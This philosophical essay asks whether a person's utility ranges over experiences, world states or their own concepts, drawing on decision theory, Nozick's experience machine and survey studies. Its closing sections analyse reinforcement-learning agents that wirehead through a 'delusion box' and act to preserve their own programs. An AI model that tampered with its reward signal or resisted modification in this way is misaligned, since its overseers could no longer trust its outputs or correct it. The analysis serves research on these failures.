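# Whether a Person's Utility Ranges over Experiences, World States or Their Own Concepts

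## What a utility function takes as its input

A utility function assigns a number to each item in some set, with higher numbers for the items that an agent prefers. Economists use such functions to describe consumers, and philosophers use them to state what makes a choice rational. Most of the theory is about when these numbers exist, how far a person's preferences determine them, and how they combine with probabilities. Less of it is about what the items are. If the function is meant to capture what a person wants, the items might be the person's own experiences, states of the physical world, or the things in the person's own picture of the world. The choice matters because the same life can have high utility under one of these options and low utility under another.

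### The domain in three decision theories

A utility function *U*: *X* → **R** assigns a real number to each item in its domain, the set *X*. If *X* is finite, a utility function can represent a person's preferences exactly when the person can compare any two items and never ranks items in a circle. Only the order of the numbers matters, so the scores 1, 2, 3 and the scores 1, 2, 300 represent the same preferences.

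To handle risk, the distances between the numbers have to mean something. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory in 1944, got the distances from lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with three holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set *U*(Amsterdam) = 0 and *U*(Cardiff) = 1, and *U*(Bangkok) must be 3/4. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. The general formula for a lottery *L* that yields outcome *x*ₖ with probability *p*ₖ is

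*EU*(*L*) = Σₖ *p*ₖ · *U*(*x*ₖ).

This is the lottery ticket's expected utility, which depends on the probabilities as well as on the utilities of Cardiff and Amsterdam. After the draw, the outcome has a utility of 0 or 1, even if the holder never opens the envelope and continues to estimate 3/4.

For von Neumann and Morgenstern, *X* is a set of outcomes, and their theorem holds whatever the outcomes are. Savage (1972) was more specific in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. Savage's *X* is a set of consequences, where a consequence is "anything that may happen to the person". The standard example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The sixth egg's condition is the state of the world. The consequences are things like a six-egg omelet,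 or no omelet and five good eggs destroyed. An act *f* assigns a consequence *f*(*s*) to each state *s*, and its expected utility is Σ *P*(*s*) · *U*(*f*(*s*)), where *P* gives the person's own probabilities for the states.

Savage suggested calling consequences "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world". Yet in the same passage he says a consequence may involve the well-being of others, and even the will of God. This is hard to reconcile with his suggestion, since another person's well-being can change without anything happening to the person who cares about it. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory avoids the difficulty by assigning utilities to propositions, such as that it will rain tomorrow.

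In all three theories, the user decides how much detail goes into *X*, and that decision can change whether a choice counts as consistent. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of Emily, who cannot decide between a red mug and a blue one, picks the red more or less at random, and then refuses £1 to swap. If *X* contains only mugs and money, no utility function fits her behaviour, because she was indifferent between the mugs a moment earlier and £1 should have been enough to make her swap. If *X* also distinguishes giving up a mug one owns from never having had it, the same behaviour is consistent.

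### Preference, welfare and reward

The history of the word "utility" makes the question of a utility function's domain look easier than it is. As Broome (1991) recounts in *Utility*, Jeremy Bentham used the word for an object's tendency to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", which he took to be the same thing. On that usage the domain hardly needs discussion, because what people pursue and what is good for them are both pleasure.

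However, a person's preferences can differ from their welfare, meaning how well their life goes for them. Schwarz's examples include a soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save comrades. The soldier prefers that death to survival but would presumably be better off surviving. Schwarz also describes a woman in an abusive relationship whose strongest desire is to please her partner. Her choices may follow from what she wants and still be bad for her. Someone who defines utility as welfare has to say that she is choosing the wrong means to her ends, when the problem is the ends themselves.

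In *Lessons from economics*, Broome traces a subtler mistake to the same ambiguity. Economists define utility as whatever number represents preferences, and then treat it as a measure of a person's good. Suppose a day is good in proportion to the hours spent on philosophy. If utility measures good directly, one hour for certain is as good as an even gamble between two hours and none. But a person might reasonably prefer the certain hour. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows their utility to be the square root of hours, which gives the certain hour a utility of 1 and the gamble an expected utility of about 0.71.

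In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves argues that "well-being" had no precise numerical scale before decision theory, so economists who adopted the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale were making a vague notion precise, not confusing two definite quantities. That may well be right about the scale, but preference and welfare still differ, because Greaves's argument starts from a ranking of outcomes by how good they are *for the person*, and the soldier's preferences do not follow that ranking.

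A reward can help explain how someone came to want a thing without being the thing they want. In reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, an agent receives a numerical reward at each step, and a training procedure adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The agent can't always observe the reward. Similarly, nicotine can strengthen a smoker's habit even when the smoker wants to quit and the habit is ruining their health.

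The question about a utility function's domain concerns preference, not welfare. People can want things other than feelings, as the soldier does, even if nothing can make their lives better without being felt.

### Hidden states and the models that contain them

Savage's egg also illustrates the terms prior, latent variable and observation history. Suppose the cook can lower the egg into water before breaking it, and that eight in ten rotten eggs float, as does one in ten good eggs. The cook's prior, the probability they assign to the egg being rotten before the test, is 0.1. If the egg floats, the probability rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 0.47. Rottenness is a latent variable, a quantity in the cook's model that the cook infers from observations and never observes directly. Even after cracking the shell, the cook observes only a smell. The observation history is the whole sequence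 of what the cook has done and sensed so far (lowered the egg, saw it float, cracked it, smelled sulphur).

Eggs also change. A good egg can rot after a week on a warm shelf, and putting it in the fridge makes that less likely. A model that includes this is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of sets of hidden states, actions and observations, the probability of each next state given the present state and the action, and the probability of each observation given the state. Most versions also attach a reward to states and actions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

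The cook's model has an ontology, which is the set of things and states it contains. In this case, these are an egg and its two possible conditions, "good" and "rotten". A microbiologist's model of the same egg might include bacterial counts and sulphur compounds but no variable for rottenness. A utility function defined over "good" and "rotten" cannot be applied to the microbiologist's model until someone specifies which bacterial counts make an egg rotten.

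A few later arguments rely on infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, in which a belief is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent scores each policy by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it, and adopts the policy with the highest score. A cook who knows only that the chance that the egg is rotten lies between 5 and 30 per cent would judge breaking it into the bowl as if the chance were 30 per cent.

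### A friend who vanished ten years ago

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) mentions in passing that a person may want someone who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, and may never find out whether they are.

Let the missing person be a friend, and suppose that a reassuring report may or may not arrive. If it arrives it is convincing, and a false one reads exactly like a true one. One utility function has experiences as its domain and gives 1 to the experience of receiving good news, 0 to the experience of silence. The other has world states as its domain and gives 1 if the friend is living happily, 0 if not. (Most people would put some weight on both. Keeping them apart makes the difference visible.)

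| | A reassuring report arrives | No report arrives |
|---|---|---|
| **The friend is living happily** | Experiences: 1; world states: 1 | Experiences: 0; world states: 1 |
| **The friend is not living happily** | Experiences: 1; world states: 0 | Experiences: 0; world states: 0 |

The functions give different utilities when the news doesn't match the facts. In the lower left, the friend is miserable, but the person is at peace because of a false letter. In the upper right, the friend is thriving somewhere but hasn't told anyone, and the person grieves.

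The person starts out 60 per cent confident that the friend is well, and thinks a letter has a 50 per cent chance of arriving if so and a 10 per cent chance if not. When the letter comes, confidence rises to 0.30 / 0.34, or about 88 per cent, so the expected utility of the world-state function rises from 0.60 to about 0.88. The utility itself is 1 if the friend is well and 0 if not, and the letter does not change it.

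World states are the more general domain. Let *e*(*w*) be the experiences the person has in world state *w*. Any utility function *U* over experiences also defines one over world states, *U*(*e*(*w*)), so the larger domain can represent a person who cares only about how life feels. But no function of experiences could reproduce the world-state entries in the table, because it would have to give the same letter two different numbers. Restricting the domain to experiences rules out in advance that anyone wants the friend to be well, apart from wanting to hear that the friend is well.

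*The Pointers Problem* explains how a person can have a utility function whose value they will never be able to work out. To choose between acts, the person needs only the expected *difference* that each act makes to that value. If the person's utility is the sum of a million strangers' happiness and an act affects only one of them, the other terms cancel, and the person never needs to think about them.

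World states have their own difficulty, because even a complete physical record does not settle what "the same friend" and "happy" mean. A record of those ten years, down to the position of every atom, might include someone in a coastal town who has the friend's body but lost all memory of earlier life in an accident, took a new name, and is cheerful in a job that the friend used to despise. If "the same friend" means the same living body and "happy" means a cheerful mood, the friend is living happily and the utility is 1. If "happy" means that life is going well by the friend's old standards, the utility is 0. It is also 0 if "the same friend" requires a continuous chain of memories, because the friend then no longer exists.

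A utility function over world states needs a rule for finding friends and happiness among the atoms. Abram Demski's essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) explains that if the universe consists of quarks and utility concerns beauty or consciousness, the function itself must detect those properties. Someone has to choose the rule, and the obvious source is the person's own concepts. This motivates a third kind of domain, the latent variables in the person's own model of the world. A function over these variables gives 1 to "my friend is happy", in whatever sense the person thinks it. The hard part is then to say what in the world, if anything, that thought refers to. It may refer to nothing, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy.

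### When two domains recommend the same act

Suppose an honest investigator offers to find the friend, help if there is trouble, and write back. Both utility functions rank hiring the investigator above not hiring, the one over experiences because a reassuring letter becomes more likely and the one over world states because the friend's life may improve. If this were the only choice the person ever faced, the two functions could seem to be different ways of describing the same preference.

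Now a forger offers a guaranteed letter, along with a pill that makes the person forget having ordered it. This is an excellent offer under the experience function, because it raises the chance of a letter from 0.34 to 1. Under the world-state function, the forger adds nothing and any fee is wasted. Robert Nozick's experience machine is the same kind of offer extended to a whole life. Two functions that agree on every option a person has had so far can still differ on the next one.

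The difference matters more when someone else does the choosing. In an example from *The Pointers Problem*, an AI tries to learn what a person wants by showing pictures from different possible worlds and asking for a ranking. The person tries to rank the worlds themselves, placing them low when the pictures include mass graves, but misses killings that no picture shows. An AI that fits a utility function to these rankings learns a ranking of pictures instead, and can conclude that the person prefers massacres to stay out of the news.

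Observing more of a person's behaviour would not necessarily settle which utility function they have. We can't learn from someone's choices how much they value the happiness of people those choices never affect. Savage thought it important that preferences show up, at least in principle, in decisions between acts, and a hypothetical decision can separate the functions. We could ask whether the person would pay someone to forge a letter saying that their friend is well. But the answer separates the functions only if the person understands that the letter would be false. If the test showed only the letter arriving, someone who wanted the news and someone who wanted the friend to be well would respond with the same delight.

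## Experiences, and the experience machine

A forged letter about a missing friend distinguishes between two utility functions only if the person knows, when choosing, that the letter will be false. The experience machine, which Nozick (1974) introduced in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, meets that condition for a whole life. People considering the offer know that the experiences will be illusory, and they forget this if they accept. Philosophers have mostly used the machine to argue that pleasure is not the only thing that makes a life good. It is also the best-known test of the idea that a person's utility function ranges over experiences, which is different from hedonism.

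### Experience and pleasure

Let *e*(*w*) again stand for everything the person experiences in world state *w*. If utility ranges over experiences, then

if *e*(*w*₁) = *e*(*w*₂), then *U*(*w*₁) = *U*(*w*₂).

On a mental-state theory of welfare, two lives that feel the same from the inside have the same utility, whatever else is different about them. Hedonism adds that pleasure and pain are the only experiences that count. Other mental-state theories count other things, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives the example of a theory on which people do well when they *believe* they are getting what they want.

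Some objections to hedonism don't apply to the wider view that utility ranges over experiences. Kraut (2024) discusses McTaggart's oyster, a creature that feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure, but lives so long that it supposedly ends up with more well-being than the best human life. This is awkward for anyone who measures well-being by adding up pleasure, but a utility function over experiences can score the human life higher, since the two lives feel very different. Nozick pointed out in *The Examined Life* (1989) that most of us would prefer a life of increasing happiness to one of decreasing happiness with the same total. A utility function over experiences can match this preference too, because the two lives are different sequences of experiences.

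A hedonist theory can hold that only pleasure matters and still allow two lives that feel identical to differ in value. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) describes one such theory, Fred Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism, in which a pleasure adds more to a person's welfare if the person takes it in something true. Joy at a genuine letter then counts for more than the same joy at a forgery.

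### The offer

In Nozick's 1974 version, neuropsychologists stimulate a person's brain so that the person thinks and feels they are writing a great novel or making a friend, while they are actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached. The person chooses two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. In the tank, they believe the experiences are really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to serve them, and Nozick asks the reader to ignore the question of who services the machines. In 1989 he made plugging in a single decision for the rest of one's life, had friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and added an optional random device for people who like some uncertainty.

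Nozick expects most readers to refuse, and offers three reasons. We want to act, not merely seem to act. We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is "an indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

Because the person picks the programme, someone who ranks struggle above comfort can choose a life of struggle. The machine can also supply the same experiences the person would have had outside. So the best programme is at least as good as ordinary life by the person's own ranking of experiences, whatever that ranking is. Refusing the machine is therefore a problem for every utility function over experiences, including those that give pleasure no special place.

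### An argument about wanting and an argument about welfare

The argument about what people want goes like this:

1. Some people who understood and believed the description would refuse to plug in.
2. Their refusal would express what they want, and would not be a mistake.
3. If their utility depended only on their experiences, plugging in would have at least as much utility as staying out, and for almost everyone it would have more.
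4. So the utility of these people depends on something besides their experiences.

(Strictly, someone for whom the two options tie could refuse at random, but few people think that their life could not feel any better.)

Bramble states the argument about welfare:

1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. Hedonism entails that it would be.
3. So hedonism is false.

With "any mental-state theory" in place of "hedonism", this covers the wider view as well.

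People disagree about which argument Nozick meant. Feldman reads the 1974 passage as a claim about psychology, since it discusses what matters to us and never mentions welfare. Bramble relies on the 1989 version, where Nozick asks whether plugging in "would constitute the very best life". Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, attributes the confusion to the word "matter", which is ambiguous. If it matters to someone whether it rains today, they have hopes that depend on the weather, whereas if they say that philosophy is all that matters in life, they may mean that nothing else makes a life go well.

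Getting from the first sense to the second requires an extra premise. One candidate is that whatever a person wants is good for them, but Nozick rejects this and holds that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it. The other is an inference to the best explanation: so many people care about reality for its own sake because it is good for them. This inference is more plausible, but other explanations are possible, and most of the literature since 2000 consists of them.

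Only the first argument is needed for the question of a utility function's domain. Silverstein defends hedonism about welfare but accepts this argument's conclusion, writing that Nozick succeeds in showing that we care about more than our experiences. Several objections that are serious for the welfare argument do not weaken the first argument, and some even support it.

### Distrust, survival and duty

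L. W. Sumner asks what happens if the power fails, the operators are sadists, or fundamentalist zealots overrun the building. This is a fair question about premise 1. Suppose a person cares only about experience, and gives ordinary life a utility of 50, life in a working machine 100, and life in a malfunctioning one −1,000. This person should refuse if the probability of a malfunction exceeds 50/1,100, or about 4.5 per cent. Silverstein suggests letting people sample the machine before they commit, and thinks most would still say no. But the Encyclopedia reports that 34 per cent of those who turned down the machine in a survey by Dan Weijers rejected some part of the description, for instance by doubting that the machine would work.

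That is a reason to distrust the raw percentages, but it does little to weaken the argument about wanting, which requires only that *some* people would still refuse if they believed the terms. Bramble explains that the welfare argument can avoid the problem altogether if we ask whether plugging in would be best for someone if the machine never in fact broke.

A stranger worry is that the person might not survive being plugged in. Nozick calls it "a kind of suicide", and someone who wants good experiences for themselves has good reason to avoid an operation that replaces them with somebody else. Christopher Belshaw argues that the machine would have to alter people drastically, because an ordinary person who suddenly rivalled Proust would notice that something was odd. Bramble replies that being plugged in while asleep still seems less than best, even though there would be no memory of a decision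 to erase. One could also choose a modest programme, such as the life one would have had anyway but without a bad back. This would require erasing hardly any memories, and I suspect few people who refused the original machine would accept this one.

In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), Bramble disputes the premise that the machine offers better experiences. A family that only pretends to love someone will get small things wrong over the years, such as a facial expression or the timing of a joke. Bramble thinks a machine might fail in the same way, and so might be unable to provide the full pleasures of love and friendship. The Encyclopedia objects that this contradicts the thought experiment, since Nozick stipulates that the machine gives the experience of being loved. Bramble accepts that plugging in would be best if the machine could do this, but adds that our intuitions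 about such a machine are nearly worthless until we have some idea how it could work.

Some people refuse to plug in because of those they would leave behind. Some of Weijers's respondents wrote that they had responsibilities to others, and a philosopher in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr could not ignore "my husband and son". Such reasons confound the argument about welfare, since plugging in might be wrong and still be best for the person who does it, but they support the argument about what people want. Once in the machine, the philosopher would not know that the husband was alone and would feel no guilt about it. Refusing for his sake therefore means wanting something about his life that will never show up in one's own experience. This holds even if the philosopher calls it a duty rather than a desire, because a utility function in the decision-theoretic sense represents the whole ranking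 of options, whatever the reasons behind it.

### Status quo bias

In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's offer. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a stranger tells you that your brain was plugged into an experience machine by mistake and that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you would like to be unplugged. If people refuse Nozick's offer because they value reality, most should say yes, but if they refuse it because they prefer the life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias, most should say no.

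In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) ran a larger set of tests. Students in four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy, each received one of seven scenarios. One was Nozick's original. Another asked whether a stranger who had already spent half of their life in a machine, and had most of their enjoyable experiences there, should connect permanently. A 2011 round had compared this stranger scenario with a version that lacked that history. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that makes life feel better without changing what a person perceives. The table gives each result as the share who chose the machine or the pill.

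| Study | Choice | Machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 79 students | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter a machine (short version) | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take the experience pill | 53% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay in the machine; life outside is worse | 88% |
| De Brigard, students | Stay in the machine; life outside is just different | 59% |
| Smith (2011), mixed sample from two countries | Stay in the machine; life outside is just different | 71% |
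| Weijers (2011 round), 93 students | A stranger should connect | 48% |
| Weijers (2011 round), 124 students | A stranger with half a life in the machine should connect | 60% |
| Weijers, later round | The same, but choices inside only feel free | 55% |

De Brigard's 88 per cent is the most quoted of these numbers, usually as the 13 per cent or so who chose reality. It is also one of the least informative, because life outside was worse in that scenario, and a preference for pleasant experiences would therefore lead to the same answer as status quo bias. Even someone who values reality a great deal might stay, and Nozick explicitly set aside comparisons with very bad lives. The scenarios in which life outside is merely different are better evidence, and they suggest that many people prefer to stay where they are. Smith objects that these scenarios do not exactly reverse Nozick's case, because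 of how they treat relationships with other people. Weijers grants that this may exaggerate the bias but thinks a good part of it would remain.

Much of the shift in Weijers's own results seems to come from asking about somebody else rather than from the status quo. In the 2011 round, adding the half-and-half history moved the answers by 12 percentage points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap between the 16 per cent who would enter Nozick's machine themselves and the 48 per cent who would send a stranger is much bigger, although the comparison is rough because the samples and wording differ. The results are therefore a serious problem for the welfare argument, which was supposed to start from something nearly everyone finds obvious. They are much weaker evidence of what the respondents want for themselves, since someone can be determined to write their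 own novel without caring whether a stranger writes one.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the pill differs in leaving a person's contact with the world mostly intact, though it may give them feelings that don't suit their situation. A person who wants a missing friend to be well could take the pill and keep searching.

More generally, choosing the machine doesn't show that a person cares only about experience. Suppose someone gives 50 points to the experiences of ordinary life, 40 to living in the real world, and 100 to the experiences of the machine. They will plug in, because 100 is more than 50 + 40, even though they value living in the real world nearly as much as all the experiences of an ordinary life. So once we remove the people who disbelieved the terms or made a mistake, the share who refuse is a minimum for the share who care about more than experience.

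For premise 2, the important question is whether status quo bias is a mistake. Emily's refusal to swap mugs was consistent once giving up a mug counted as a separate outcome. Likewise, a person may want to keep *this* life, with these friends and this half-finished novel. A utility function over experiences cannot represent that preference, because the person would never notice the loss after plugging in. Anyone defending such a function has to say that refusing to plug in is an error the person would correct on reflection. That is believable if the person was just nervous about change, but much less so if they want to go on raising their actual children.

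De Brigard's later book chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adds risk aversion to the list of biases and points to virtual environments such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. But their satisfaction is weak evidence about the experience machine, because they know they are in a virtual environment and meet real people there. People in the machine would have neither that knowledge nor contact with others.

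Philosophers cannot dismiss the surveys by appealing to their training, because Löhr found that their answers were only slightly more consistent across scenarios than laypeople's. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of laypeople misread or resisted the description.

Kelly Inglis tested hedonism more directly in a 2021 study at a Chinese university. She described a world in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that produces a constant, heroin-like high with no virtual world, and asked whether this was a good future that we should try to achieve. Only 5.3 per cent said yes. That counts against the idea that only pleasure matters, but someone who cares only about experience could also reject this future, since a life of varied experiences feels quite different from an unbroken high.

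### Can pleasure explain the desire for reality?

A more ambitious hedonist reply is that pleasure itself explains why we want reality. According to Silverstein, people who want to keep track of reality tend to end up happier, and desires that lead to happiness grow stronger. The desire for happiness as such tends to be self-defeating, so it weakens. Over time we come to want reality for its own sake, and our intuitions about welfare follow our desires. Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, also calls for hedonism to be taken more seriously, and explains the intuition by evolution. Early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who valued accomplishment for itself were better hunters and received a larger share of the food. Rawlette (2010) adds that hedonism may even justify treating other things as ends in themselves, if people who do so enjoy their lives more.

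This defence of hedonism about welfare has some force, but it proves less than it seems to. Bramble asks how a desire for reality is supposed to produce the intuition that contact with reality is good for people in general, and which intuitions about welfare would survive if we explained them in the same way. I think Lin (2015) makes the decisive point in *How to Use the Experience Machine*.

Pleasure could shape all our desires without being the only thing that is good for us. Similarly, even if our values exist because they helped our ancestors reproduce, that does not make reproduction the only thing worth valuing.

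The explanation fails as a reply to the argument about wanting, because the cause of a desire is not its object. Years of pleasant company may have led someone to want a friend to be well, but what they want is still for the friend to be well. The essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* makes a related point about consequences. Someone who takes an ibuprofen to finish a blog post will also be in less pain, but relief need not have been the only reason for taking it.

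Psychological hedonism, the theory that nobody ever wants anything except pleasure, would defeat the argument. People who refuse the machine look like counterexamples, since they knowingly turn down the more pleasant option. A psychological hedonist can reply that they are avoiding the dread they would feel just before the switch is flipped, as people do when they put off the dentist, and no doubt some are. But as Silverstein observes, a person who dreads an artificial life already seems to want more than good experiences. The hedonist's remaining option is to posit an unconscious desire for pleasure behind every refusal, and then it is hard to see what behaviour could count against the theory. Lemos (2004) likewise concludes, after considering Silverstein's criticisms, that the machine is still a good argument against psychological hedonism.

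### Two lives that feel the same

Crisp suggested a cleaner comparison between two lives. Life A is pleasant, rich and autonomous, and includes writing a great novel and making important scientific discoveries. Life B feels exactly the same from beginning to end, but takes place entirely in an experience machine. Mental-state theories imply that A and B are equally good for the people who live them, so if A is better, those theories are false. Lin argues that this is the right way to use the machine, because it appeals directly to a judgement about welfare. Nobody has to switch lives or trust a machine, so neither attachment to the status quo nor distrust of the machine should affect the judgement. Lin concludes that the comparison gives us some reason to reject hedonism but does not decisively refute it.

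Not everyone has the intuition. Bramble finds it far more natural to say that A and B are equal than to say that plugging in would be best, and even wonders whether there are two people here, since there is only one stream of experiences. Bramble also describes a Same-Experiences Machine, which calculates exactly what would have happened to a person outside and feeds them those experiences. Bramble thinks plugging into it would be no worse for the person than staying out. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offer another explanation for the preference for A. A contributes something to the world and B doesn't, so people may be mistaking a moral judgement for one about welfare.

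In 2017, Richard Rowland asked survey participants which of two equally pleasant lives a stranger should choose, and more than 90 per cent chose the one in touch with reality. One flaw is that participants could not answer that the lives were equally good. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, identify a deeper difficulty, which is that choosing the real life means giving up no pleasure. Anyone even slightly unsure that hedonism is true should therefore choose it, because it might be better. The choice reveals little about how much reality matters, or whether it contributes to welfare at all.

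The choice between A and B can still test whether utility depends only on experiences. If it does, equal experiences always mean equal utility, and a person would be indifferent between the two lives. Any strict preference, however slight, contradicts that claim. This holds even if people choose A for moral reasons, because wanting to contribute to the world is a preference about the world. Comparing the two lives can't measure how strong the preference is. For that we need Nozick's original offer, in which people have to give up bliss to stay in reality.

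Nozick's 1989 discussion includes an example without a machine. He says we would not wish our children a very satisfying life that depended on deceptions they never detected, with critics who snicker behind their backs and a partner who has secret affairs. Bramble doubts that a family could keep up such a deception for years without making the victim's experiences worse. But suppose the deception is perfect and the parent will die without learning of it. A parent who still hopes that the child's partner is faithful wants something that makes no difference to the parent's or the child's experience.

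### What the people who refuse might want

Nozick concludes that we want to live "in contact with reality", but people may have other reasons for refusing the machine. Kawall (1999), in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-Being*, imagines an offer of an extremely happy and productive life in the real world, on condition that you move away for good and lose all contact with the people you love. Kawall thinks that most of us would refuse this too, even though the life offered is real. Perhaps people who refuse the machine want to be with particular people. Bramble reports that many of us would happily enter a communal machine with everyone we love. Nozick found a shared tank less objectionable than a private one, but still objectionable.

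Sharing a virtual world with others also makes it less clear what the machine takes away. Crisp argues in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality* that climbing Kilimanjaro in a shared virtual world can take as much planning, skill and risk as climbing the mountain in Tanzania. Whether the climber has climbed anything real depends on what the word "mountain" refers to. The essay *Contact with reality* argues more generally that being plugged into a machine does not by itself determine how much contact with reality a person has.

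Some people may care how a result comes about as well as what the result is. Nozick imagines a result machine that produces in the world any outcome its user would have produced, and he finds it disturbing because it lives our lives for us. A parent who stays out of the tank so that the children are looked after could, in principle, leave the job to a result machine that looked after them as well. But the machine couldn't give a novelist who wants to have written a book what she wants, even if it produced the same book word for word.

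## Reward signals and observation histories

Experiences are hard to write down exactly, so computer scientists instead define utility over a list of an agent's actions and sensory inputs. This approach is similar to the view that utility ranges over experiences, but more precise. It lets them calculate what such an agent would do if offered something like an experience machine.

### Utility over a list of inputs

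An agent and its environment take turns. At each step *t* the agent performs an action *a*ₜ and receives an observation *o*ₜ, so after *m* steps its observation history is *h* = *a*₁*o*₁*a*₂*o*₂ … *a*ₘ*o*ₘ. In reinforcement learning a reward *r*ₜ usually arrives as part of each observation, and the utility of a history is the sum

*u*(*h*) = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ.

In a broader version, *u* can be any function of *h*. In both versions, two worlds that produce the same history have the same utility, even if they differ in other ways.

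The standard case is an idealised agent called AIXI, which Hutter describes in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and discards those that contradict its history. Each remaining program *q* gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length ℓ(*q*), so a 10-bit program has four times the weight of a 12-bit one. The score of a plan *π* is then

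*V*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) · *R*(*q*, *π*),

where the sum runs over the remaining programs and *R*(*q*, *π*) is the total future reward if *q* is the true environment and the agent follows *π*. AIXI follows the plan with the highest score. If a 10-bit program and a 12-bit program were the only ones left, and only the shorter one predicted a reward of 1 for pressing a green button, AIXI would expect 0.8 from pressing it. No computer could carry out the full calculation, but it defines exactly what the agent does.

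The main attraction of a utility function over rewards or observations is that it still applies after the agent changes its theory of the world. As de Blanc notes in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), an agent can replace its whole model of the world while its possible inputs stay the same. A cook who stops classifying food as "good" or "rotten" and starts thinking in bacterial counts still smells the same smells, so a utility function over smells needs no translation. But de Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory for building agents, because the builders care about changes in the world and the reward is only a proxy for them.

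A sum of rewards also determines how bad it is to die. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an agent with two options. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is an even chance that the agent's history stops before the reward arrives. If the first step is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4 and so on, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If 2 is subtracted from every reward, the safe policy is worth −1 and the dangerous one 0, so the dangerous one is better. The zero point was arbitrary in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, but it matters here because an agent receives no rewards after its history stops, so death counts as zero.

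Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to utility functions that are not sums of rewards. These functions can give a history that stops early a value other than the sum of its rewards, but that value still can't depend on what happens afterwards, such as how a parent's children get on after the parent's death.

### The delusion box

Wireheading means getting a high reward by manipulating the reward signal instead of what the signal was meant to track. The name comes from experiments in which rats could stimulate their own brains through a wire. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models wireheading with a "delusion box", which applies a function *d* to each observation from the environment before it reaches the agent. The agent writes *d* as part of its action. At first *d* leaves observations unchanged, and the agent has to discover the box by exploring.

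An agent that maximises reward will program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects if it does the task honestly in a world with a box. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Doing the task is worth at most *P* · *r̄* + (1 − *P*), even on the generous assumption that the task pays the maximum if there is no box. So altering the signal wins once

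*P* > 1 / (2 − *r̄*).

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the threshold for *P* is 2/3. At *P* = 0.7, the box is worth at least 0.70 per step and the task at most 0.65.

Ring and Orseau next consider an agent with a goal, whose utility is 1 at the moment its observations show that it has reached the goal. Each step of delay halves the value, so the agent looks for the shortest string of observations that would count as success and has the box produce it. If faking success takes 3 steps and achieving it takes 10, the agent will use the box as soon as it gives the box a probability above 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128. A third agent, which gets utility from predicting its next observation correctly, makes the box output something monotonous because it would sometimes predict the real world wrongly.

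Only an agent that seeks knowledge behaves as its designers intended. Its utility increases with the number of possible environments its observations rule out. Observations it writes itself contain no information about the world behind the box, so it has no lasting use for them.

The word "delusion" is slightly misleading for the reward maximiser. Nozick's customers have to forget that they entered the tank, but this agent can alter the reward and leave the rest of its observations unchanged, so it knows what it has done and can still see the world. It is also right about its utility, since a history full of 1s is the best one according to *u*.

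Hutter guessed that AIXI probably would not "take drugs", since an early death would leave it with little reward in the long run. That may be true of drugs, but the box does not harm its user. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's program, which can in effect kill the agent. They argue that under reasonable conditions the ideal reward maximiser then acts just like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own program intact, because only death can lower its total once it receives the maximum reward at every step.

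### Scoring the future with the present utility function

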